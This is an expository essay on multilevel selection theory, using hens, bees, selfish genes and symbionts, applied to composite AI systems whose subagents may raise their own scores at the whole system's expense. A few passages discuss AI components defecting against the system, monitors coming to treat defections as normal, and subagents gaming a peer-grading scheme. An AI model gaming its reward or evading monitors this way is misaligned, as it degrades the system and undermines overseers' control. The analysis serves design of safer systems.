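# Keeping the Components of Composite AI Systems Aligned with the Whole

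## How selection on the parts can work against the whole

A composite AI system produces its output from several distinguishable parts, such as subagents that each handle part of a task, members of an ensemble, or agents in a swarm. Developers often train, choose or copy these components partly based on their individual scores, and a component can sometimes raise its own score in a way that makes the whole system perform worse. Evolutionary biologists have argued about the same kind of conflict since the 1960s. Their theory of multilevel selection describes how selection acts on individuals and their groups at the same time, and one of its clearest demonstrations comes from egg farming.

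In 1982 William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding White Leghorn hens to live several to a cage. Caged hens peck and sometimes kill each other, which farmers usually manage by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. Muir did neither, and instead housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a unit. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported that annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, compared with 9.1% among unselected hens living one to a cage. Annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Much of the increase came from hens living longer (average survival rose from 169 days to 348), but the daily laying rate also rose, from 52% to 68%.

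Breeding from the best individual layers produced hens that did worse in groups than unselected hens. The commercial Dekalb line, from which Muir had drawn his original stock, was selected for another twenty years for eggs laid in single-bird cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a comparison of the lines by Muir's group. The commercial hens laid the most eggs when caged alone. In cages of twelve the order reversed, and by 58 weeks of age 89% of the commercial hens had died, compared with 54% of an unselected control line from the original stock and 20% of the group-selected line.

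*When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (ProSocial World, 2016) gives a more dramatic version of the story, which circulates widely. In this version, Muir bred the most productive hen from each cage of nine, and after a few generations six hens in a cage of nine were dead. This is hard to reconcile with Muir's remark, in the interview on the same page, that breeders moved hens into single cages because nobody could tell which bird in a shared cage had laid an egg. The documented comparison, with the Dekalb line, supports a slightly different lesson. A hen living alone gains nothing by bullying, so the commercial programme can't have rewarded bullying directly. It rewarded laying and ignored what a hen did to her neighbours. The geneticist Bruce Griffing had already shown in theory that if the genes that help a bird's own output also tend to harm the birds around her, selection on individual output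 will increase the harm.

In Muir's doctoral work on flour beetles, selection came closer to rewarding the harm itself. He selected beetles for survival in groups with scarce food, and he told ProSocial World that the line evolved to grow fast, pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

### What can act as selection in an AI system

Muir is wary of extending the lesson beyond genetics. "I can only talk about this in the aspect of genetics," he said in Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order*, after management speakers had begun using his hens as a parable about offices. The poultry results don't show how subagents will behave. But the method of accounting for selection does carry over, because it requires only a set of variants and a process that keeps, copies or strengthens some of them more than others according to a score.

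Ordinary AI practice has several such processes. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts with a number called the reward, and a gradient update then shifts the model's weights slightly to make high-reward behaviour more probable. Developers try several prompts for a subagent and keep the one that did best. Operators make more copies of agents that users choose and delete those that nobody uses. Some search algorithms deliberately select at two levels. *Epigenetic opportunities for evolutionary computation* describes an evolutionary algorithm called MLSGA, which scores both individual candidate solutions and whole subpopulations of them.

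All of these fit a very general definition of fitness. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines it as a variant's share after a round of selection divided by its share before. If a subagent produces some behaviour 10% of the time before an update and 12% of the time after, the behaviour has a fitness of 1.2 for that round, even though nothing was born or died.

A gradient update acts as selection when the variants are behaviours within one model. When the variants are whole subagents, the same update changes each subagent between rounds rather than selecting which ones to copy. Both descriptions are legitimate, but an analysis has to use one consistently.

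The conflict also requires components that can act with some independence. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, reserve the term "collective intelligence" for systems whose parts have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their surroundings. A subagent rewarded in training for finishing its own piece of work may well be able to improve its own standing at the expense of the whole system, whereas a transistor has no way to do this to a chip.

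### The two-level Price equation

George Price was a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s. The equation that carries his name says how the average value of a trait changes from one round of selection to the next. In the form that Frank uses for groups in *The Price Equation Program* (2018), it reads:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, and p̄ is their share in the whole population. The symbol w stands for a group's fitness relative to the average group, so a group that leaves 10% more descendants than average has w = 1.1. Δp is the change in p within a group.

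The first term, Cov(w, p), is a covariance. It is positive when groups with more cooperators also leave more descendants, and it measures between-group selection: change caused by some groups outdoing others. E in the second term means an average over groups, each one weighted by its fitness. This term measures within-group selection, the change caused by some members of a group outdoing other members of the same group. (It measures only that so long as members copy themselves faithfully. Any other systematic change in the members between rounds lands in the same term.)

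Suppose eight members of one group of ten cooperate, and two members of another group of ten do. Each member's fitness is 10, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it cooperates. In either group, a member who stops cooperating gains 1 and loses 0.5 because the share of cooperators falls. Its own fitness rises by 0.5, while the group's total fitness falls by 4. An AI component is a defector in the same sense if it raises its own score and lowers the performance of the whole.

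In the first group, eight cooperators with a fitness of 13 each leave 104 descendants and two defectors with a fitness of 14 each leave 28, so the cooperators' share drops from 80% to 78.8%. In the second group, two cooperators with a fitness of 10 each leave 20 descendants and eight defectors with a fitness of 11 each leave 88, so the cooperators' share drops from 20% to 18.5%.

The share of cooperators fell in both groups but rose overall, from 50% to 51.7% (124 of 240 descendants), because the first group, which had more cooperators, grew more. In the equation, the groups have relative fitness 1.1 and 0.9. The between-group term is +0.030 and the within-group term is −0.013, which add up to the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

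If each group instead has five cooperators, the two groups do equally well, so the first term vanishes. Cooperators have fitness 11.5 and defectors 12.5, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.9%. The only change from before is how the individuals are sorted into groups, since the individuals and payoffs are the same.

The gain in the first case is also temporary if the two groups keep growing separately under the same rules. The overall share of cooperators climbs for eight rounds, to about 59%, and then starts to fall, because by that point the first group makes up most of the population and the share of cooperators within it is still falling. Eventually, cooperators disappear from both groups. To prevent this, something has to re-create differences between groups frequently. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, makes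 the general point that the more rounds of selection run inside groups for each round between them, the more selection within groups dominates. This applies to a team of subagents that gets thousands of individual updates for every comparison between teams.

Capping what groups can produce does similar damage. If a developer keeps ten descendants from each group, however well the group did, the groups contribute equally and the first term is again zero. The cooperators' share falls from 50% to 48.7%, even though the groups differ as much as they did at the start.

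### When cooperation spreads

The example hides a simple rule. A group's average fitness is 10 + 4p, because each cooperator adds 5 to the group's total and pays 1. The between-group term is therefore 4 times the variance of p across groups, divided by the population's average fitness of 12. Inside any group a cooperator has 1 less than a defector, so the within-group term is minus the average variance within groups, again divided by 12. Write Vb for the variance between groups, Vw for the variance within them, and Vt for their total:

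Δp̄ = (4Vb − Vw) / 12 = (5Vb − Vt) / 12

The second step only replaces Vw with Vt − Vb. The result is positive exactly when 5 × (Vb/Vt) > 1. The ratio Vb/Vt, the share of the trait's total variation that lies between groups, is the group members' relatedness, r. In the first case Vb is 0.09 and Vt is 0.25, so r is 0.36, and 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 exceeds the cost of 1. With both groups at 50%, r is zero and selection can't favor cooperation. The break-even point is r = 0.2, which this population reaches with the groups at roughly 72% and 28%.

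The general statement is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) gives the usual form, in which selection favours a cooperative behaviour if br > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, r the relatedness of recipient to actor, and c the cost to the actor.

The worked example uses what *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* calls "whole-group" relatedness, which counts the actor as a member of its own group, so b and c don't exactly match Hamilton's terms. In Hamilton's version, a cooperator's net cost is 0.5, because half a unit of the benefit comes back to it. The other nine members gain 4.5 between them, and relatedness to those nine is about 0.29, so the benefit weighted by relatedness is 1.3. The margin is 0.8 on either measure, but their zero points differ. Groups of ten drawn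 at random average a relatedness of about 0.1 on the whole-group measure and zero on Hamilton's.

Relatedness in this sense is a statistical measure of resemblance, and shared ancestry matters only so far as it produces resemblance. Frank illustrates this with a model of early cells, each holding a few competing chromosomes. If the pattern of descent and the mutation rate stay fixed, larger mutations still make the chromosomes in a cell less alike, and the chromosomes evolve to compete harder. This definition is useful for thinking about AI components, which have no parents in the ordinary sense but can resemble each other more or less.

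In the same model, each member puts a fraction z of its effort into competing with its neighbours. Its share of the group's output depends on how its z compares with the group's average, and the output shrinks as that average rises. Selection drives z to 1 − r and everyone's fitness to r. If members of a group are no more alike than strangers (r near 0), competition uses up nearly all of the output, and the best competitors end up as badly off as the rest.

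Muir's group later tested, in effect, the role of relatedness alone. They kept Japanese quail in cages of sixteen and selected individual birds for body weight in two lines, using identical selection procedures. They housed half-siblings together in one line and assigned birds to cages at random in the other. Muir and colleagues report that the random line's response to selection did not differ significantly from zero, while the family line's was about ten times as large. Mortality was 6.6% in family cages and 8.5% in random ones. Selecting individuals is apparently tolerable when cage-mates carry the same genes, because a bird with a genetic tendency to bully then tends to grow up among bullies, which lowers its own weight. Muir told ProSocial World that individual selection and group selection are the same thing in the limiting case of a cage full of clones.

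### Two senses of multilevel selection

"Selection between groups" can mean two things. The philosopher Samir Okasha did much to clarify the difference in his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, building on a distinction by John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler. In the first sense, the evolving population is made up of individuals who live in groups. Groups matter because they affect how well their members do, and a group's fitness is the number of new individuals it produces. In the second sense, the evolving population is made up of groups, which can found daughter groups, split or die out, and a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces.

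Counting a group's offspring and counting the groups they form can give different results. Gardner's *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) repeats an example of Okasha's in which group A produces twelve offspring in four groups of three, and group B produces twelve in three groups of four. The groups tie on number of offspring, but A is ahead on number of offspring groups. Gardner instead measures success by expected long-term genetic contribution, which is the same whichever way one adds it up.

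The worked example shows selection in the first sense, since it tracks cooperators and no group ever founds another. The same is true of many composite AI systems, where a developer trains the subagents inside various teams but never copies a whole team. Copying an entire system, with its prompts, weights and division of labour, and then dropping the versions that perform worse would be selection in the second sense. The difference matters because selection in the second sense can favour features that belong to no single component, such as how the system routes work between subagents.

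Biologists use the two senses of multilevel selection to describe major transitions in evolution, in which formerly independent units become parts of a new kind of individual. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* lists four: separate replicating molecules gathered into genomes, simple cells became complex cells with a nucleus, asexual single cells became sexual ones, and single cells became multicelled bodies. On an influential view, each transition moves from the first sense to the second. At first, the group is a setting in which individuals do well or badly, and by the end the group itself reproduces and its members no longer reproduce independently.

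Cooperation alone doesn't make a group a genuine whole. Ellis (2013), in *Multi-Level Selection in Biology*, cites Okasha's argument that a group becomes one, with adaptations of its own, only once it has adaptations that suppress competition among its members. Even then, the suppression can be incomplete. Frank mentions yeast cells in which shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than complete ones and spread inside the cell, although they make the cell less fit.

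### Group selection or kin selection

Before the 1960s, biologists often explained behaviour as being for the good of the species without asking how selection could produce it. George Williams and John Maynard Smith criticised this practice, arguing that selfish members would invade cooperative groups unless conditions were unusually favourable: small groups, little migration, close relatedness within groups, and whole groups that die out or reproduce at different rates. Kin selection, Hamilton's theory that helping spreads when it benefits others who carry the same genes, became the standard explanation of altruism. Muir recalled in the ProSocial World interview that when he proposed group selection for hens, several colleagues laughed openly because everyone believed the idea was dead.

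Muir replied that a breeder can impose the favourable conditions. He chose the size and membership of each group, prevented migration between groups, and decided which birds would mate. A developer of composite AI systems has at least as much control, so the classic objection, that nature rarely meets those conditions, has much less force there, though it still has some. A pig-breeding company had good results with group-selected lines until it was sold, and the new owners got rid of the animals because they were attacked when mixed with ordinary pigs.

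Many biologists now hold that the group and kin accounts are mathematically equivalent. Both start from the total covariance between trait and fitness. The group account splits it into a part between groups and a part within them. The kin account uses regression to split it into the effect of an individual's trait on its own fitness and the effect of its partners' traits, weighted by relatedness. The algebra above converts one into the other in a single line. Gardner concludes that "a fierce, decades-long debate had been largely over nothing". Frank accepts the equivalence but usually prefers the kin version, because real cases often involve several kinds of interaction, which are awkward to describe in the group version.

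Some critics of the equivalence object to the broad meaning of relatedness. According to Kramer and Meunier's *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016), Edward O. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler think that extending the word beyond actual kinship loses a useful idea, and that kin selection in the narrow sense is a special case of multilevel selection.

A more technical complaint concerns what b and c mean. Suppose a task succeeds only if at least seven of ten members cooperate. Adding a seventh cooperator then turns failure into success, while adding a third changes nothing, so no single number is "the benefit of cooperating". If b and c are fixed payoffs, Hamilton's rule can give wrong predictions here. Defenders avoid this by defining b and c as regression coefficients estimated from the population. The rule then always gives the correct direction of selection, but the coefficients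 can shift whenever the mix of cooperators does, and critics doubt that such a rule explains much. Matthijs van Veelen, one of the most persistent critics, compared the Price equation to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that this advice is very useful to somebody who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) derives a separate Price-like equation for every possible model of how fitness depends on behaviour, with a corresponding nested family of rules. Many tasks that AI teams do have thresholds of this kind, so the simple rule with a constant b should be treated as a first approximation for them.

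*Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024), also by Frank, finds that the kin-selection and group-selection interpretations of a simple model are identical. But the model stops working when competition within groups and competition between groups happen on different timescales, as with competition within a species and competition between whole lineages.

Most specialists take an intermediate position. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of these models, 68 of which discussed equivalence. Of those 68, 39 treated equivalence as depending on the case, 14 accepted that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent but said they explain different things, 12 accepted equivalence without such a qualification, and three rejected it.

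The qualified position seems right, mainly because the between-group term doesn't show what caused one group to do better than another. The term is positive whenever groups with more of some trait do better, even if their members never interact. A herd of fast buffalo will outlast a herd of slow ones even if each animal runs for itself. Similarly, an ensemble with more accurate members will outscore another even if the members never affect each other, and this will appear in the equation as selection between groups. Telling such a case from real cooperation takes information the equation doesn't contain, such as how the same components perform alone and together. Muir's group had that information, which is why the reversal between single cages and cages of twelve is more informative than either set of egg counts alone.

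### Policing, shared fate and bottlenecks

Biologists have identified several arrangements that keep selection on the parts in check, and each one works on a particular piece of the equation.

Policing is action by other members, or by the system, that removes the gain from defecting. It reduces the within-group term, which depends on defectors doing better than cooperators in their own group. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 on every defector makes cooperators and defectors in the same group equally fit, so the within-group term drops to zero. The standard case in nature is honeybee workers destroying each other's eggs. Monkeys have a looser form of policing. Millhouse and colleagues report work by Jessica Flack on groups in which monkeys signal submission to those they judge stronger. The signals show which monkeys are dominant, and a few clearly dominant animals can then intervene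 in others' fights with some confidence.

Under shared fate, a component can be kept or copied only if the whole succeeds. This enlarges the between-group term because entire groups succeed or fail together. Muir applied shared fate by keeping or rejecting whole families. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* draws lessons for research from animal breeding, team sports and professional organisations, and finds that all three shift evaluation from individuals toward the groups that contain them. Shared fate doesn't by itself stop members of a successful group from competing over what the group gains.

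A bottleneck is a stage at which each new whole starts from one or very few copies. Members descended from a single founder start out identical, so the variance within the group (Vw) is zero, relatedness is 1, and selection within the group has no differences to act on. Bodies that develop from a single cell are the familiar example.

The table applies each arrangement to the worked example for one round, starting from a population in which half the members cooperate.

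| Arrangement | Between-group term | Within-group term | Cooperators after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups at 80% and 20%, no check | +0.030 | −0.013 | 51.7% |
| Policing: each defector loses 1 | +0.039 | 0 | 53.9% |
| Shared fate: only the better group leaves descendants | +0.300 | −0.012 | 78.8% |
| Bottleneck: each group grows from one founder, one a cooperator and one a defector | +0.083 | 0 | 58.3% |

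Shared fate appears to work best here, partly because discarding half the population is such strong selection, but it is the only one of the three arrangements that leaves the within-group term almost unchanged. Once the worse group is gone, no second group remains for comparison, and the cooperators' share of the surviving group, now 78.8%, continues to fall each round.

A bottleneck loses its effect in a different way, as new variation arises. Frank describes a model of microbial colonies, each founded by genetically identical cells. Without mutation, selection has no differences to act on within a colony, and the microbes evolve the balance of fast feeding and efficient growth that is best for the colony. When mutation is added, variants that take up resources faster appear and spread within the colony, and the longer colonies last, the more evolution favors fast feeding over efficient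 growth. Copies of a single language model would also start out identical. If each copy then kept learning from its own score, the copies would diverge, and selection within the team would again have differences to act on.

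## Honeybee colonies: workers that destroy each other's eggs

The workers in a honeybee colony are all daughters of one queen, but she mates with 10 to 20 males, so the workers are much less genetically alike than the cells of a body. Selection inside the colony can therefore act on differences between workers, including whether they lay eggs. Workers can't mate, but they still have functional ovaries. In bees, ants and wasps, an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker can have sons without mating. If the colony rears them, they carry her genes into the next generation, including any that inclined her to lay.

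Producing those sons is a form of defection, because workers who lay eggs do little else and the colony produces less as a result. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) reports that in three species of wasp, colonies with laying workers and no queen produced 50%, 74% and 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. Losing the queen may account for some of the difference, but observers of one of these species never saw a laying worker forage.

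Ratnieks and Visscher noted in 1989 that only about one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son. The main reason is that other workers find and eat the eggs that workers lay, a behavior biologists call worker policing.

### Sons, brothers and nephews

A worker who eats another worker's egg makes room for one of the queen's. She loses a nephew and gains a brother, so whether this helps spread her genes depends on how closely she is related to each. Relatedness here is the chance that a gene picked at random from the worker has a copy, by descent, in the male.

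A worker's son has no father, and each of her genes has a 1/2 chance of reaching him, so her relatedness to him is 1/2. Her brother gets all his genes from the queen. A random gene in the worker has a 1/2 chance of having come from the queen, and the queen had a 1/2 chance of passing the same copy to the brother, so the worker's relatedness to her brother is 1/4.

A nephew is a sister's son, so the calculation starts with sisters. Genes from the queen again contribute 1/4. The fathers' contribution depends on how many males the queen mated with. Suppose there were k of them and each fathered an equal share of the workers, so that two workers have the same father with probability 1/k. A male bee has a single set of chromosomes and all his sperm are identical, so his daughters share everything they got from him, which is half of their genes. A sister then passes half of her genes to her son:

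relatedness to an average sister = 1/4 + 1/(2k)

relatedness to an average nephew = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

If the queen mated once, a worker is related to another worker's son by 0.375 and to a brother by only 0.25, so on relatedness alone she does better to leave another worker's egg. If the queen mated with two males, both values are 0.25. With ten, the worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons falls to 0.15. Relatedness therefore favors removing other workers' eggs once the queen has more than two mates, and honeybee queens have far more.

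A worker still benefits genetically from laying eggs herself. She is related to her own son by 1/2 however many mates the queen had, so her genes would spread most if she laid eggs and ate everyone else's.

### How many eggs survive

In 24 trials with 20 colonies, Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers treat worker-laid eggs differently from queen-laid eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) report that 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs had survived after 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. Because more than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, policing is better measured by relative survival. A worker-laid egg was about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid one, which makes policing 98.5% effective.

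A different method gives nearly the same answer without moving any eggs between colonies. Workers lay an estimated 7.3% of a colony's male eggs, but researchers found only 37 workers' sons among 28,980 adult males. For the share to drop that far, the survival rate of worker-laid eggs must be about 98.4% lower than that of the queen's male eggs.

Policing could also discourage workers from laying eggs in the first place. If workers' eggs almost never survive, laying them wastes time that could be spent rearing relatives, so selection should favour workers who don't lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in nine wasp species and the honeybee by comparing the effectiveness of policing with the share of workers whose ovaries were active. Five of the ten species are shown below.

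| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

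Across all ten species, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94), and the pattern held after correcting for shared ancestry. With a queen present, more workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, which is the opposite of what kin selection alone would suggest.

Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation between species can't show that policing causes the restraint. The last column of the table helps here. Policing stops when a colony loses its queen, and the share of honeybee workers with active ovaries then rises from 0.07% to 36%. Among the queenless colonies, closer relatedness does go with less laying, as it should if relatedness restrains workers and policing normally hides the effect. (Losing the queen changes other things as well, including the chemical signals she gives off. Wenseleers and colleagues think that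 workers use these to tell whether she is there, and that the signals don't suppress laying directly.)

### Frank's model

The arithmetic of brothers and nephews applies only where members choose between two kinds of relative. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, treats the problem more generally. He starts from the model of competition within groups whose result appeared in the previous section. A member competes with its neighbours at level z, the group's average level is Z, and the member's fitness is

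w = (z/Z)(1 − Z)

The group produces 1 − Z in total, and z/Z is the member's share relative to the average. A member who becomes slightly more selfish gains a larger share, which adds 1/Z − 1 to its fitness for each unit of z. But its group-mates resemble it, so a member with a higher z also tends to be in a group with a higher Z. Relatedness, r, measures by how much. Each unit of Z costs the member z/Z², so selfishness stops increasing when

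1/Z − 1 − r(z/Z²) = 0

At that point everyone behaves alike, so z = Z, and the equation reduces to Z = 1 − r.

Frank then lets each member spend an amount a on policing, at a cost of c per unit. The group's average spending is A:

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)(z/Z)] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Policing at level A divides a fraction A of the group's output equally among its members and leaves the rest open to competition. It also prevents a fraction A of the damage that competition does.

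Take a group with no policing, where Z = 1 − r and output is r. A member who starts to police pays cr for each unit, because the cost scales with the group's output. In return, the group's average policing is higher by r, and each unit of average policing restores 1 − r of output. Policing therefore spreads if r(1 − r) > cr, which simplifies to

c < 1 − r

If policing lowers the fitness of those who do it by 0.1 and relatedness is 0.3, policing spreads until it is complete, and everyone's fitness still rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If relatedness is 0.95, policing can't get started, but there is little need for it because self-restraint alone gives a fitness of 0.95. Frank (1996) called it surprising that low relatedness favors policing more than high relatedness does. This happens because members of a loosely related group compete harder, so repressing the competition recovers more fitness.

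The result depends on Frank's assumption that policing takes a fraction of what the group produces, so that it takes least in groups that competition has already ruined. If members instead gave up a fixed amount c per unit of policing, however well the group did, the same algebra would give r(1 − r) > c, and policing would spread only at intermediate relatedness. Near r = 0, a member who policed would mostly be helping non-relatives. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, found a similar tension in explicit genetic models. Higher relatedness strengthens selection for policing directly, but it also reduces competition and with it the benefit of policing. When the two traits feed back on each other, less related groups can end up with more policing.

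Frank's model also differs from honeybee colonies in that self-restraint falls as policing increases, because selection favours members who compete harder over whatever remains unpoliced. With r at 0.3 and c at 0.1, they compete as hard as they can once policing covers about 41% of output. Honeybee workers, by contrast, mostly stop trying to lay eggs. The difference seems to arise because policing in Frank's model undoes the harm of a blocked attempt, whereas a worker who lays eggs has stopped foraging whether or not the eggs are eaten. AI components that lose nothing when a monitor blocks them would presumably be closer to Frank's model, and training would do little to discourage further attempts.

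Wenseleers and colleagues included the work lost when workers lay eggs in a version of the model for insect colonies. They expect about 54% of workers to lay eggs in a large colony with no policing and a queen that has mated ten times. The observed share is under 0.1%, far too low for relatedness to explain. For queenless colonies, the simplest version of the model predicts 70%, roughly double the observed 36%, though the prediction would be lower if laying reduced productivity more steeply.

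They also calculated how effective policing must be before selection favours workers who never lay. The threshold depends on the number of workers divided by the number of laying workers it would take to match the queen's output of male eggs. At honeybee levels of relatedness, and if productivity falls in proportion to laying, the threshold is 78% when that ratio is 10, 97.8% when it is 100 and 99.8% when it is 1,000. Bigger colonies need more effective policing because each worker who lays instead of working reduces productivity by a smaller fraction.

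### Dead eggs and efficient colonies

An alternative to the relatedness explanation, proposed in 2004, is that many worker-laid eggs are dead or dying and the workers are just cleaning up. Two studies found that workers' eggs hatched less often than the queen's, one found no difference, and one found that the queen's hatched slightly less often. A stronger objection is that workers don't police dead eggs that the queen laid. Poor viability may account for some of the shortage of workers' sons, but it doesn't explain why workers discriminate by who laid the egg.

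Colony efficiency is a stronger rival explanation. If laying workers neglect their work, destroying their eggs can benefit everyone in the colony even when the queen has mated once. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested relatedness and efficiency as explanations in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should produce them wherever they are more closely related to nephews than to brothers. Workers were more closely related to nephews in 43 of the species, but in 30 of these they produced less than 10% of the males. The share of males that were workers' sons was not significantly associated with relatedness in any of the analyses.

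This rules out relatedness as the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence on whether relatedness affects policing. Hammond and Keller measured the males' parentage, and workers may have few sons either because others eat their eggs or because they lay few. Low relatedness encourages egg-eating, while high relatedness encourages workers to lay fewer eggs, so the two effects could partly cancel out. Wenseleers and Ratnieks measured policing itself and found it more effective in species with lower relatedness, although the correlation was modest (−0.60) and came from the same ten species. Evidence from within species is also mixed. Saxon wasp workers police only in colonies whose queen has mated several times, as the relatedness argument predicts, but Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which the males' parentage contradicts that argument.

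Policing in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* is hard to explain by either relatedness or efficiency. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers in young colonies leave worker-laid eggs alone and start policing only once the colony is large. Relatedness stays constant throughout, so it can't explain the change. A simple efficiency argument would predict policing in young colonies, because worker reproduction harms them the most.

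Both benefits probably matter, in proportions that vary between species. Hammond and Keller accept that relatedness may act together with costs. Frank's model is partly about efficiency, since a member that polices gains only through the output that policing restores to its group. The efficiency part of the theory is more useful for designing composite AI systems because it doesn't depend on bees' unusual family structure.

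### The parliament of genes

The same problem arises inside a single organism. Chromosomes come in pairs, and normally each member of a pair has an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg. *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation* (Frank, 2003) credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with the insight that when the chances are equal, a gene can leave more copies only by helping the whole organism leave more offspring.

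In *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) use the title term for stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when this harms the organism. In fruit flies, a set of linked genes called Segregation Distorter kills sperm that carry the partner chromosome if that chromosome has a target sequence named Responder. A larger share of the surviving sperm then carries the distorter, but the male is less fertile.

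Leigh argued that the rest of the genome acts as a "parliament of genes". Most genes gain nothing from a distorter and share the harm it does, so selection favours any of them that suppress it. They also far outnumber it, so there are many more places where a suppressing mutation can arise.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models this for genes that gain by shifting some trait of the organism, such as its ratio of sons to daughters. A gene that suppresses the distortion spreads if it harms the organism less than the distortion does. Weak distorters therefore survive but do little harm, and selection tends to make them stronger until a suppressor can spread.

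Their estimate of the average distortion over evolutionary time depends on the share of the genome that benefits from it. If a fraction θ benefits, and distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average is θ/(1 − θ) of a distorter's full strength. The human genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome in females, so the average distortion would also be about 4% of full strength.

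Scott and West leave Segregation Distorter out of this analysis, because it gains by killing rival sperm and doesn't need to change any trait of the fly. Evidence from flies suggests that the genome suppresses it anyway. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains derived from a natural population and found that suppressors were widespread. The genome doesn't always eliminate selfish elements, however. *Ancient gene drives* discusses some that have neither taken over nor disappeared, and may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

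### What policing needs in order to work

Police must recognise a defection to stop it. Honeybee workers probably rely on a chemical mark that the queen leaves on her eggs, and in some "anarchistic" lines workers lay eggs that escape policing. Recognition can also change with experience. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports an experiment in which groups of workers lived without a queen for nine weeks. At the start, 4% of worker-laid eggs survived a day with ants assigned to live among such eggs. By the end, 77% did, compared with 24% in groups that had lived with queen-laid eggs and 18% in groups that had seen no eggs. The ants had apparently come to treat the eggs around them as normal. A monitor that keeps learning from the output of the agents it monitors could plausibly come to treat their defections as normal too. Police also cannot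 reach some defections, as in species where a larva can turn herself into a queen inside a closed cell.

Policing must also be less of a burden than the harm it prevents, a condition in both Frank's model and Scott and West's. Eating an egg takes little effort, but destroying queen-laid eggs by mistake adds to the burden. Such mistakes are rare in the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*. In 16-hour trials, 96% of queen-laid eggs survived, compared with only 9% of worker-laid eggs.

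The police must gain nothing from cheating, or other police must be able to stop them. Most genes meet this condition easily, since they get no benefit from a distorter elsewhere in the genome. Worker bees meet it less easily, because each would gain from having sons. Some biologists have proposed that policing began as competition between laying workers who ate each other's eggs, which they call "selfish" or "corrupt" policing. It removes other workers' gain from laying but preserves or even increases the egg-eater's own. In honeybee colonies today, nearly all of the police have inactive ovaries, and any worker who does lay has thousands of sisters ready to eat her eggs. Like a laying worker who eats others' eggs, a subagent that grades its rivals' work while competing with them for reward can gain from cheating, unless something else checks its grades.

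## Symbionts, and bodies that start from a single cell

Honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers have already laid. Shared fate and bottlenecks work through how parts reach the next generation, and can remove much of the gain from defecting before any defector appears. Microbes that live inside a host show the effects of shared fate, and bodies that grow from a single cell show those of a bottleneck.

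### Passing from parent to offspring

A symbiont is an organism that lives in or on another, its host, and may help or harm it. In vertical transmission, a host passes the symbiont to its own offspring. In horizontal transmission, the symbiont moves between hosts that need not be related, by contact or through the surroundings. A symbiont that spreads only vertically is passed on only when its host reproduces, so it benefits from whatever helps the host reproduce. A symbiont that can spread horizontally can exhaust its host and still do well if it reaches other hosts first.

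In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested this with f1, a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria). It doesn't kill the bacterium. An infected cell keeps dividing while it releases new viruses, and its daughter cells inherit the infection, so the phage can spread by either route. When the researchers forced phages to rely on vertical transmission, they evolved to do less harm and lost the ability to infect new cells. Presumably, making infectious particles used up the bacterium's resources and no longer brought the phage any new hosts.

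Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, compared the two routes of transmission in algae that live inside jellyfish. In one treatment the algae passed only from parent to offspring, and in the other they spread by infection. The algae that spread by infection evolved to multiply faster inside their hosts and leave them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew less and produced fewer offspring than those in the first treatment.

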